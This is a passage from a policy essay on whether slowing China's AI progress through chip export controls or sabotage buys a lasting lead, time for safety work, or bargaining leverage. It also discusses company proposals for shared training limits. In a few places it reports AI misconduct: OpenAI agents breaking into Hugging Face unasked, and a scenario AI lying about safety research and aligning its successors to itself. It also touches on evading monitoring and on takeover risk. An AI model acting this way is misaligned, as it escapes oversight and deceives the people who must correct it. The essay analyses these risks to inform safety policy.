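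If nostalgebraist is right, the episode is evidence against lasting leads, because OpenAI's acceleration put it ahead for a while, and then Anthropic accelerated too and caught up. But both companies are American and could buy the same chips, so their rivalry is a poor guide to what happens when one side has far less compute.

### The evidence from OpenAI

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models on text from the company's own code. Pretraining loss measures a model's error in predicting text before the later stages of training, so a lower loss means better predictions. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

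This break is larger than the one at Anthropic, but it is weaker evidence on whether AI research speeds itself up. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, so when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of human research at once and use compute it had not yet exploited. Such a backlog would produce a sudden burst of improvement that fades once the company has worked through it.

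A fall in loss also doesn't translate directly into capability. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Two capability indices show no break matching the one in OpenAI's data. METR's researchers hypothesize that the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

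Both sets of data fit either the early stages of a compounding process or a single jump followed by steady progress. Distinguishing between these explanations requires seeing whether the pace rises again as the new models take over more of the research, which will need at least another generation of models.

### Bottlenecks in compute

New methods have to be tested, so a shortage of compute could stop the feedback loop even if AI supplied unlimited research labour. Davidson thinks the Anthropic evidence counts against the most extreme version of this objection, that extra labour barely helps, because progress doubled without faster growth in training compute. It doesn't count against a milder version, in which compute limits progress to several times today's pace. If the limit were five times today's pace, a six-month lead would grow to be worth two and a half years of progress at today's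 rate, and then stop growing.

Davidson adds that some algorithms may work only at larger scales, so researchers could not discover or use them without bigger training runs. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next twelve months. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so this conclusion is hard to assess.

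Compute bottlenecks strengthen the case for chip controls, even though they weaken the case for an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli uses a formula in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With equal labour but a tenth of the compute for experiments, a follower would improve its algorithms only about a third as fast as the leader. Its initial six-month lag would grow every month, even if progress never accelerated. Advocates of export controls therefore don't need an intelligence explosion to make a good case for a widening lead, as long as the restrictions keep working and the follower can't copy the leader's discoveries.

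### Timing the delay

Even if the leader's progress compounds, a temporary delay produces a lasting lead only if the delay is still in effect when progress is fastest, the leader keeps its secrets, and it turns better AI into economic or military power before the follower catches up.

A one-off attack, whose effect soon fades, would have to come just before the critical period, so the attacker would need to know when that period was starting. Even well-placed observers may disagree about that. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, although Anthropic had not concluded this.

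A foreign government would usually know less. Mowshowitz observes that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had not accelerated, apart from a single jump. The acceleration is much clearer once the unreleased models are included. This is another reason to prefer lasting restrictions imposed in advance, although a government must then accept their drawbacks for years, and the intelligence explosion may never come.

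### Keeping the follower from copying

The lead also disappears if the follower can steal the leader's work. A single theft of the leader's newest model would erase a lead that years of export controls had built. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. In the example of 1/(T − t), a follower that steals the newest model once a month is never more than a month behind. One month before T, the leader is then at most twice as capable as the follower, rather than seven times.

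Delaney thinks China could expect to stay close by stealing models, particularly if it can still do so deep into an intelligence explosion. But China would still need chips to run them. If the leader has ten times as many suitable chips, it can run ten times as many copies of the same AI researcher. China would match the leader's software at first, then fall behind again because it would have fewer AI researchers and could run fewer experiments to improve what it had stolen. It would have to keep stealing, and the leader could try to stop it.

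A leader can also keep its best models for internal use, which prevents a follower from training on their outputs. However, this does nothing to stop spies, and the leader gives up income from customers. Anthropic evidently thinks its research methods are worth protecting. According to METR, the company said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is some evidence that the leading companies still have secrets that would help a follower, but it doesn't show that they could keep those secrets from a determined intelligence service for long.

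Security is at least as important as the delay itself. Moving the follower from six months behind to twelve roughly doubles the leader's advantage close to T, but only if nothing leaks. A government that spent heavily on slowing a rival but left its own laboratories easy to steal from would probably gain little from an explosion.

### Turning capability into power

James Fearon, whose doubts about a disarming strike appear in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses how long it can take a country to put better AI to use. An AI system might design an excellent drone swarm, but someone must then build the factories, organise production and train people to use the weapons. Each step involves thousands of decisions by people with different interests. Fearon suspects that the largest military gains will go to the country that makes its defence industry much more efficient, and that this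 depends more on its government and society than on its AI.

The usual reply is that advanced AI would speed up these steps too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Forethought's William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who expect that if AI continues to scale without an agreement to slow down, "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely". It also cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half saw at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

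If technology advanced at ten times the normal pace, a six-month lead would be worth five years of ordinary progress. That is a large advantage, but armies with a five-year lead in technology have often failed to win easily. The six-month lead would be decisive only if progress were even faster or the leader could make the lead last longer.

A similar test applies to economic growth. Suppose two economies are the same size, and one starts to grow rapidly six months before the other and stays six months ahead. The table shows what the leader gains.

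| Time for output to double | Leader's output relative to the follower's | Leader's share of their combined output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.04 | 51 percent |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 59 percent |
| 6 months | 2 | 67 percent |
| 1 month | 64 | 98 percent |

Even if output doubled every year, far faster than anything in economic history, a six-month lead would give the leader only a modest edge. A short lead alone would let a country outgrow its rival only if output doubled in much less time than the lead lasted. Software might improve that quickly, but power stations and factories take time to build.

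The leader could use its first large gains from AI to buy up scarce chip-making equipment, attract the world's investment or secure the energy its rival needs. The rival would then grow more slowly even after it reached the same level of AI. This is a more plausible way for one country to outgrow the rest than a fixed lag of six months, but the leader's economy would have to grow substantially before the rival has comparable AI.

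### Whether nuclear weapons cancel the lead

Fearon argues that nuclear weapons protect even a weak state from coercion as well as invasion. Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side usually won a war. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent. A country with superintelligence would therefore find it hard to force China or the United States to give up anything they considered vital.

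To escape this auction, the leader would have to disarm its rival or build a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time, while the rival could add decoys more cheaply than the attacker could identify them. A cyberattack on nuclear command systems would probably disable them only for a while, so the attacker would have to follow it with a physical strike or overthrow the rival's government. Delaney considers a more speculative method, in which tiny drones jam missile launchers, and thinks dozens of warheads might survive it.

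Fearon allows that AI could bring more limited military gains. The first country to use it well might seize or hold territory that its opponent doesn't consider vital. If one side could find every flaw in its own networks while disabling the other's military communications, its conventional forces could gain a great deal, "at least in the short run". Fearon doesn't know whether such a one-sided advantage is realistic, or whether a country could develop one without its rival noticing.

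The best reply to Fearon is that a leader could keep its lead without invading. Nuclear weapons protect a country's territory and government, but they do less to protect its share of world trade or the pace of its AI research. Few governments would start a nuclear war over one failed training run, so a leader with a temporary advantage in cyberattack could ruin the follower's training runs month after month and turn a six-month lead into one of several years.

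A long campaign of sabotage might be different. Delaney estimates a chance of about 70 percent that China would expect to lose its government or its standing as a great power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. A government that believed this would see sabotage of its AI program as a threat to its survival, and would bid high in Fearon's auction to stop the sabotage. The leading country would have to slow its rival enough to keep the lead, while convincing it that falling behind was not worth a war.

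## The case that delay buys time for safety work

A country that is ahead can also use its lead for safety work rather than to overpower its rivals. Amodei made this argument in an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. If the United States were two years ahead of China, it might spend six months of that lead on safety. If the two were level, neither would have much reason to stop for safety work. A country can widen its lead by building faster, but that leaves less time to be careful. Amodei favours export controls because they widen the lead by slowing the rival.

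### The leader has to slow down too

Suppose the leader will reach a dangerous level of capability in January 2028 and the follower in July 2028. An export control that delays the follower by 12 months, to July 2029, increases the lead from 6 months to 18, but the first dangerous system still arrives in January 2028. The world has no extra time to prepare for it unless the leader also slows down.

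If the leader wants to finish at least three months ahead, the control lets it pause for 15 months instead of 3. The first dangerous system then arrives in April 2029. In general,

longest safe pause = original lead + delay to the follower − months kept in reserve.

Slowing a rival only sets the maximum time the leader can give to safety work before the rival catches up. If the leader keeps its lead instead of using it for safety work, it has longer to prepare defences before a second dangerous system appears, but the first system is no safer. The leader cannot use the same months both to extend its lead and to pause for safety work. The case for a lasting lead depends on pressing ahead while progress is fastest, which is when advocates of safety work want to stop.

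The formula also assumes that the follower's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes this in a discussion presented by Rodriguez and Cox. He argues that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing the United States slows China too. If the follower moved at half speed once it had nothing new to copy, a six-month lead could allow up to a year of pausing. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of rough research notes on how a careful company should use its lead, argues that slowing down early has almost no downside where security is so poor that leaked American models drive most Chinese progress. American companies might then go only as fast as China could go by itself. To the extent that this is true, the leader can gain time by slowing down, without doing anything to its rival.

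### How much time, and for what

Most of the safety work that needs time is either alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, or control research, which looks for ways to prevent serious harm from systems that don't. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) matches different amounts of time to different amounts of political will. Those amounts of time span a wide range, and other estimates fall within it.

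| Proposal | Time for safety work | Where the time comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, Plan A | 10 years | Strong international cooperation |
| Greenblatt, Plan B | 1 to 3 years | A lead secured by the US government |
| Amodei, September 2026 | 1 to 2 years | Coordinated slowing of AI development |
| Greenblatt, Plan C | 2 to 9 months | The leading company's own lead |
| Amodei, earlier interview | 6 months | Part of a two-year American lead |

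Plan D has almost no institutional support beyond a small team inside a company, with a limited share of the company's compute. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E, which has the least political will. The plans differ in far more than time, so the gap between these estimates doesn't show how much a month of delay would reduce the risk. A government that cooperates with its rivals for a decade would presumably also regulate its companies and pay for research.

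For measures short of war, the important step is moving from Plan C to Plan B. A chip control that added a year to a six-month lead would give the United States 18 months, well within the range for Plan B. Anthropic has argued that acting against export-control evasion and distillation might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Amodei wants to spend about that much time on alignment, so little of the lead would be left over. A lead of that length is also far shorter than the decades that Barnett and Scher fear may be necessary.

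AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a scenario in which the United States and China postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Neither country could gain ten years by slowing only the other.

*AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario (Kokotajlo and Lifland), allows much less time, with China just a few months behind the United States as superintelligence approaches. According to TBPN Digest (2025), researchers at the leading American company discover that its AI has lied about safety research and is aligning its successors with itself. The evidence is still speculative, and the people in charge must decide whether to stop. In one ending they race on and humanity dies out. In the other they slow down, concentrate American compute in one project, and bring in outside researchers and oversight. They avert extinction, but a small committee ends up with power over the superintelligence.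 A few months are enough in this story because the company finds the problem in time and its new alignment methods work. The scenario shows how a short lead might be used, but it is not evidence that a short lead would be enough.

### Why a late month may be worth more

Calls to pause AI date back to 2023. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause then would have achieved little, because the models could barely act on their own or deceive anyone. He says studying them to solve alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models give researchers plenty to study. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

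The roadmap adds that AI systems can do more of the safety work as they improve. By default, it recommends pausing when AI is capable enough, in principle, to take over both AI research and safety work. The company would then use most of its lead to make the systems trustworthy before handing the research to them. It should keep some of the lead in reserve, because the AI systems will also need time to build their successors carefully.

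If AI help makes safety research ten times as fast, researchers can do as much in a three-month pause as they would in two and a half years without that help. But if a tenfold increase in labour only doubles the pace, as Cotra estimates for AI research as a whole, they can do only as much as they would in six months without it.

People may also become the bottleneck, because researchers have to check the work of an AI they don't yet trust. The roadmap expects that beyond a certain level a smarter AI would add little, since humans would have to hold it back until they understood its results. Waiting for AI to reach that level is also dangerous, because control methods may fail before then. The plan is meant to make the best of a short lead, but the roadmap says a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably still the most likely outcome.

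If the late months are the most valuable for safety work, a lasting limit on the rival's chip supply is again better than a one-time disruption, whose effect soon fades. But security work has to start earlier. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, warns that American laboratories are not on course to protect their models against a foreign state. If a company puts off security until the critical months, its rival may steal its models and erase the lead it planned to use for safety work.

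### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the tension between safety and speed when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

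A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If another team succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. Enmity is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When all teams know each other's capabilities, the result depends on Δ, the gap in capability between the top two. The leader always wins, with a safety level of

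s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

This formula follows from the runner-up's choice. To win, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety below s − Δ, so its chance of success would be less than s − Δ. Accepting second place gives it an expected payoff of s(1 − e), which is at least as good when s is at most Δ/e. The leader can therefore raise its safety s up to Δ/e without provoking a challenge.

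The table applies the formula to a leader whose government slows the runner-up.

| Situation | Gap Δ | Enmity e | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any measure | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60 percent |
| The gap grows by half | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40 percent |
| The gap grows by half and enmity rises | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5 percent |
| The gap equals enmity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

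In the first row, the runner-up could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, for about a 20 percent chance of success. Second place is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the runner-up gains nothing by doing so. Widening the gap makes the leader safer, but angering the rival can cancel the benefit. Risk falls only if the gap grows by a larger proportion than enmity does. This favours measures that remove a lot of capability and cause little offence. Sabotage may remove little capability and cause a lot of offence.

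Armstrong and colleagues also find that the race is safer when capability matters more than risk-taking, and usually when fewer teams take part. If µ is 2 and enmity is 1, for example, the average risk is 42 percent with two teams and 67 percent with five, assuming every team knows every other team's capability. With two teams, the risk falls to 33 percent if each knows only its own capability, and to zero if neither knows even that. A team that knows its closest rival is just behind has a reason to take risks. When enmity is low and capability matters little, though, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own.

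The model leaves out much of the real problem. The gaps between its teams are differences in capability, not months, and the contest ends when one team wins, so a second AI never arrives. Its teams can choose how safe to be, whereas real developers may not know how to make their systems safe however long they wait. Most importantly, a team in the model gains nothing from finishing sooner than it has to, so a leader will always give up speed for safety until the runner-up becomes a threat. A real company also loses revenue when it waits.

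### Whether a leader would spend its lead

In the model, how careful the leader is depends on its gap to the nearest competitor, wherever that competitor is. Suppose one American company has a capability of 0.9, another has 0.8 and a Chinese company has 0.6. Cutting the Chinese company's capability to 0.4 doesn't make the leader any more careful, because the other American company is still only 0.1 behind.

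American companies do compete hard with one another. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes an outright race for market share and investors' money, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. The company is preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, though this is the company's own account of its restraint.

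METR, an outside evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July 2026, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. It also judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. The protection that comes from limited capabilities disappears as the models improve. If METR is right, even a leading company that puts unusual emphasis on safety still has most of its safety work ahead of it.

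Companies sometimes pause AI development. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, as writing that the company paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". This is good evidence that a company will accept a loss after something has gone badly wrong, but weaker evidence that one would stop for a year or more while everything seemed to be working.

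A government could remove much of the pressure by imposing the same limits on every domestic company. Amodei said this in the earlier interview and added that no comparable body has authority over both the United States and China. Voluntary limits are harder to arrange. Amodei's first essay on pacing notes that some forms of coordination between companies face legal obstacles and would need government support. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to get all the leading developers to agree.

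In late November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would not cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example by finding a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman endorsed the general approach, with limits that would move as safeguards improved.

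According to Pachocki, OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once their loss reached about 0.76. In a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. At the pace Cotra and Denain measured after February 2026, the loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in five or six months, compared with roughly three years at the earlier pace. Returning to the earlier pace would therefore gain more time than most of the plans for using a lead require.

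Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea on 4 December and offered to work on shared measures. But he objected to relying on pretraining loss, because it leaves out reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

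Kaplan adds that a company could avoid the limit by making its loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

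Even comparing losses is difficult because each company tests its models on its own code. Davidmanheim also points out that Anthropic's models split words into more pieces than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per piece. The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks, whereas Kaplan's reply mentions evaluators who work inside the companies.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that publishing the figures shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. Based on Armstrong and colleagues' model, this could encourage a close rival to take risks. But competitors have little reason to respect a limit that nobody can check, so any workable agreement will probably require companies to reveal some information.

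The exchange shows that the leading companies can now discuss concrete limits. It doesn't yet bind any of them, and a limit among American companies would leave out their Chinese competitors. Slowing China and limiting American companies therefore depend on each other. The companies may use up the extra time competing among themselves unless the government limits them, and the government will hesitate to do that without a lead over China.

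Parrack thinks the United States can slow down and still make up the lost time. It has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory could do research about 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart if their AI were equally capable. At that rate, the American laboratory would need less than seven months to make up a six-month delay. Slowing down may set it back even less, because accidents, failed training runs and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months. The argument depends on the United States keeping its compute advantage.

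### The follower's own safety

A leader that finishes safely still has to deal with the follower's AI when it arrives. The best outcome is for the leader to find an alignment method that is easy to adopt and give it away. Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek would be welcome to copy Anthropic's safety methods. But according to the roadmap, competitors who are racing hard would probably refuse any method that slows them down much. The leader would then have to stay far ahead, make a deal or stop them by other means.

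Slowing the follower could make this problem worse. Suppose its government had planned six months of safety work and then loses a year to sabotage. By skipping the safety work, it could cut the delay to six months. A chip shortage may have a similar effect, because testing a model takes compute that engineers could use to improve it.

How much safety a follower would sacrifice to catch up probably depends on whether it thinks it can still win. A state that is slightly behind has the most to gain from cutting corners, while one that is years behind may see little point. That favours a long delay over a short one. But a rival that fears for its survival may keep racing even when its chances are poor, and nobody has measured how a year's delay changes the safety decisions of a national AI program.

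### Whether time won by force is poor time

Force may also make the extra time less useful. Much safety research depends on people in different organisations checking each other's work. The first step in Amodei's plan is to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can report whether a company is keeping its promises. A laboratory that has just suffered sabotage has good reasons to restrict outsiders' access instead. The isolation and staff screening that Choussat expects after serious cyberattacks would make theft harder, but they would also make it harder for anyone to notice a dangerous model or warn others about it.

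An attack also gives the government a reason to put the program under military control. Officers responsible for beating an enemy may be less willing to pause than a company worried about its reputation, and they can classify evidence that would alarm the public. Government control doesn't have to work this way. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the authorities concentrate the country's compute but also bring in outside experts. But that government is responding to evidence of misalignment, and one responding to sabotage would be more likely to see outsiders as a threat.

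These effects fall first on the state under attack. If the United States damages Chinese projects, American researchers can keep working openly until China retaliates. After that, they too work in secret, and the months they gained are worth less. Secrecy has one possible benefit, since risk in the race model is lower when teams know less about each other. But Armstrong and colleagues caution that secrecy can also prevent the trust teams would need to reach an agreement.

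Export controls raise the problem less. They limit a company's chips without giving it reason to suspect its staff or cut itself off from other researchers. DeepSeek publicly released the weights of its R1 model while American controls were in force. According to Amodei, some of the company's chips probably arrived through smuggling or shell companies, so the controls may have encouraged secrecy about hardware more than about research. The controls have not ruled out cooperation either. In his second essay, Amodei welcomes a hotline the United States and China set up in 2026 for reporting AI incidents, but still calls for keeping the chip controls.

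Export controls could cause some of the same changes as sabotage, but more slowly. If China centralises its compute, as CSIS predicts, its government will gain power over the companies that need chips. If it then treats AI as a military program, outside researchers may lose access even without an attack on a data centre. The objection is strong against sabotage, but it applies to export controls only if they push the rival's government to make these changes.

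## The case that delay buys bargaining leverage

Delay can also give a government bargaining leverage, because the rival may make concessions to end it. A government that restricts the rival's access to chips can offer to lift the restriction in return for a concession. It can also threaten to tighten the restriction, or to repeat an attack, unless the rival gives way. The concession might be a limit on AI development or something unrelated, such as a promise to buy soybeans. Even a delay too short to produce a lasting lead could provide leverage if the rival dislikes it enough to bargain.

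### What makes a measure tradable

Suppose a measure will cost the rival L if it applies. The rival puts the chance of this at q if it refuses the terms and at r if it accepts them. Accepting makes sense only if the concession costs less than

(q − r) × L.

When a government offers to lift a control already in force, q is close to 1 because the control will almost certainly stay if the rival refuses. If the harm to the rival, L, is 10 and the rival is sure that conceding will bring relief, it would give up as much as 10. If it sees a 60 percent chance that the control will stay or return even if it concedes, it would give up at most 4. When the government only threatens a control, the rival may also doubt that it will act. If the rival puts q at 50 percent and r at 30 percent, it would give up at most 2. If the government will never lift the control, r is 1 and the rival has no reason to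 concede, however much the control hurts it.

Only losses that the rival can still avoid count towards L. An export control causes new losses every month, and lifting it stops them. A ruined training run is a loss the rival has already suffered, so the attacker can only offer not to ruin another.

Covert sabotage is a poor bargaining chip, even as a threat. A government that offers to stop has to admit what it did, which invites retaliation and may expose a method that works only once. The rival also can't check that the sabotage has stopped. Training runs fail for ordinary reasons, and after a settlement every unexplained failure would look like a breach. Delaney's idea that small acts of sabotage leave time for a settlement therefore works only if the rival knows who is responsible and what would satisfy them. The government could tell the rival both in a private message, but that would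 not help the rival distinguish sabotage from an accident.

Relief from restrictions can also be hard to reverse, since a rival keeps the chips it has bought. Renting out compute preserves more leverage than selling chips, but the rival will pay less for access it could suddenly lose.

Two governments that distrust each other can exchange concessions in instalments. If each delivers a tenth at a time, neither can lose much more than a tenth to a broken promise. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, for example, Iran received major sanctions relief only after inspectors had confirmed its first steps. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), says China has learned to keep its promises to the United States "step by step".

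### When to bargain

A control loses bargaining value as the rival becomes able to do without the restricted goods. Suppose a control will keep a rival short of chips until the start of 2030, when the rival's own factories will meet its needs, and each year of shortage does the rival 10 units of harm. At the start of 2027, lifting the control would spare the rival three years of shortage, so it would offer concessions worth up to 30 units. At the start of 2029, only one year of shortage would remain, so it would offer at most 10.

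The holder also benefits from keeping the control. If that benefit is worth 6 units a year, a holder that waits until 2029 gets 12 from the control and at most 10 from the deal, or 22 in total. It could get up to 30 by bargaining at once. But if the control is worth 12 a year to the holder, more than the rival loses from it, no deal would be acceptable to both sides in any year.

The table also includes a case in which the rival's need for chips is growing, which might seem to favor waiting. In this case, the annual cost of the shortage doubles each year, from 10 in 2027 to 20 in 2028 and 40 in 2029. The table shows the most the rival would give up at the start of each year.

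| Deal | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady need, control lifted for good | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Growing need, control lifted for good | 70 | 60 | 40 |
| Growing need, control lifted for one year | 10 | 20 | 40 |

Growth in a rival's needs is not enough by itself to make waiting worthwhile. A rival that foresees those needs counts the later years, when the control will hurt it most, from the start, so permanent relief is worth less to it with each year that passes. Relief for a single year does become more valuable, which favours short licences that the side imposing the control can reprice.

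Waiting can also bring a better offer if the rival underestimates its future needs. A rival that expects to lose 10 in each year of shortage would offer at most 30 for relief in 2027. If AI then proves far more useful than it expected, it might offer 40 in 2029 for relief from the last year alone. Its offer could also rise if its chip factories fall behind schedule, because the shortage would then last longer and do more damage each year.

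The start of an intelligence explosion would sharply raise the value of chips, so a rival might concede the most then to have a control on them lifted. But the control would also be worth more than ever to the country imposing it, which might refuse to trade it away.

### What the United States has traded

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Nvidia then sold the H20 there, a weaker chip best suited to running finished models. In *The H20 Problem*, the Washington think tank IFP counted pending Chinese orders for more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion, and urged the government to block them. The government did so in April 2025 but reversed itself that summer. According to Lawfare's podcast, it let Nvidia and its competitor AMD export such chips in exchange for a 15 percent payment to the US government.

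The payment came from American companies, not Beijing. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* reports that by late September, China's internet regulator had again told Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia chips.

A more balanced exchange followed on 30 October 2025, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea. TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) describes it as a freeze for a freeze. Washington suspended its affiliates rule, which had stopped blacklisted Chinese companies from buying through subsidiaries not on the list, and Beijing paused the rare-earth export limits it had imposed in retaliation. In its *Fact Sheet* (2025), the White House claimed broader Chinese concessions, including commitments to effectively eliminate China's mineral controls and end its retaliation against American chip makers. Either way, the United States gave up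 a control largely to remove a Chinese countermeasure.

In December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much more powerful Nvidia chip. The Commerce Department wrote this into its licensing policy on 13 January 2026. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains that officials would now review each application on its merits instead of presuming denial. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* adds that countries such as Russia and Iran still face the presumption of denial. A 25 percent charge on the chips could raise about $6.75 billion, which implies sales of about $27 billion.

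The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) objects that the United States got little in return for chips that China didn't want. Events partly support this. According to The Washington Times, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified in the spring that no H200 sale was final and that China's own policy was an obstacle. But demand did appear. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter to 25 October 2026.

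Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026 without settling the dispute over chips. In Beijing in May, China agreed to buy farm goods and Boeing jets, and the two sides agreed to set up boards for trade and investment, according to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit*. In Washington in September, they agreed to mutual tariff cuts covering $30 billion, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). They also extended the trade truce, but only by two months, to 10 January 2027. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was buying the 25 million tons of soybeans it had promised. China was behind, however, on a pledge to buy $17 billion of other farm goods.

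Then American policy tightened. In mid-November Nvidia disclosed that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips, without giving a reason. The new US rule on remote access to chips took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's public summary of the meeting mentioned neither chip controls nor the truce, according to AsiaOne. Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, told Reuters that China had won an easing of the technology embargo while the United States had "gained nothing" strategically. His assessment leaves out the value of avoiding a wider trade war, which was presumably what Washington wanted most.

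This record makes American promises of relief hard to believe. The H200 decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, so Beijing could expect relief without making concessions. The November restrictions followed a scandal at Nvidia that drew attention to how American compute was reaching Chinese customers. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), says officials in Beijing attribute the restrictions to divisions inside the administration. If controls loosen and tighten for American domestic reasons, q falls and r rises, and Beijing gains less from a concession. AI Central argues that each reversal taught Chinese planners that the United States could restore access to its chips and then revoke it.

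The latest American threat has a similar weakness. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said Washington would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. Those controls would punish past smuggling, so China can't avoid them by making a concession now.

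### Talks on AI itself

AI has been on the agenda alongside trade. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, and the channel for reporting AI incidents that Amodei welcomed. The dialogue's next exchange is planned for November. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had urged them to use the dialogue to discuss how to moderate the speed of AI development, though it did not expect a treaty.

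After the Shenzhen meeting, the news site BigGo Finance reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI. According to China Money Network, the only pledge in China's summary was more cooperation. None of these reports mentions either side trading a chip control for a limit on AI. The dialogue shows that the two countries can start talking about AI while the controls remain, but each would give up far less by agreeing to a hotline than by slowing its own program.

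### Three paths for American controls

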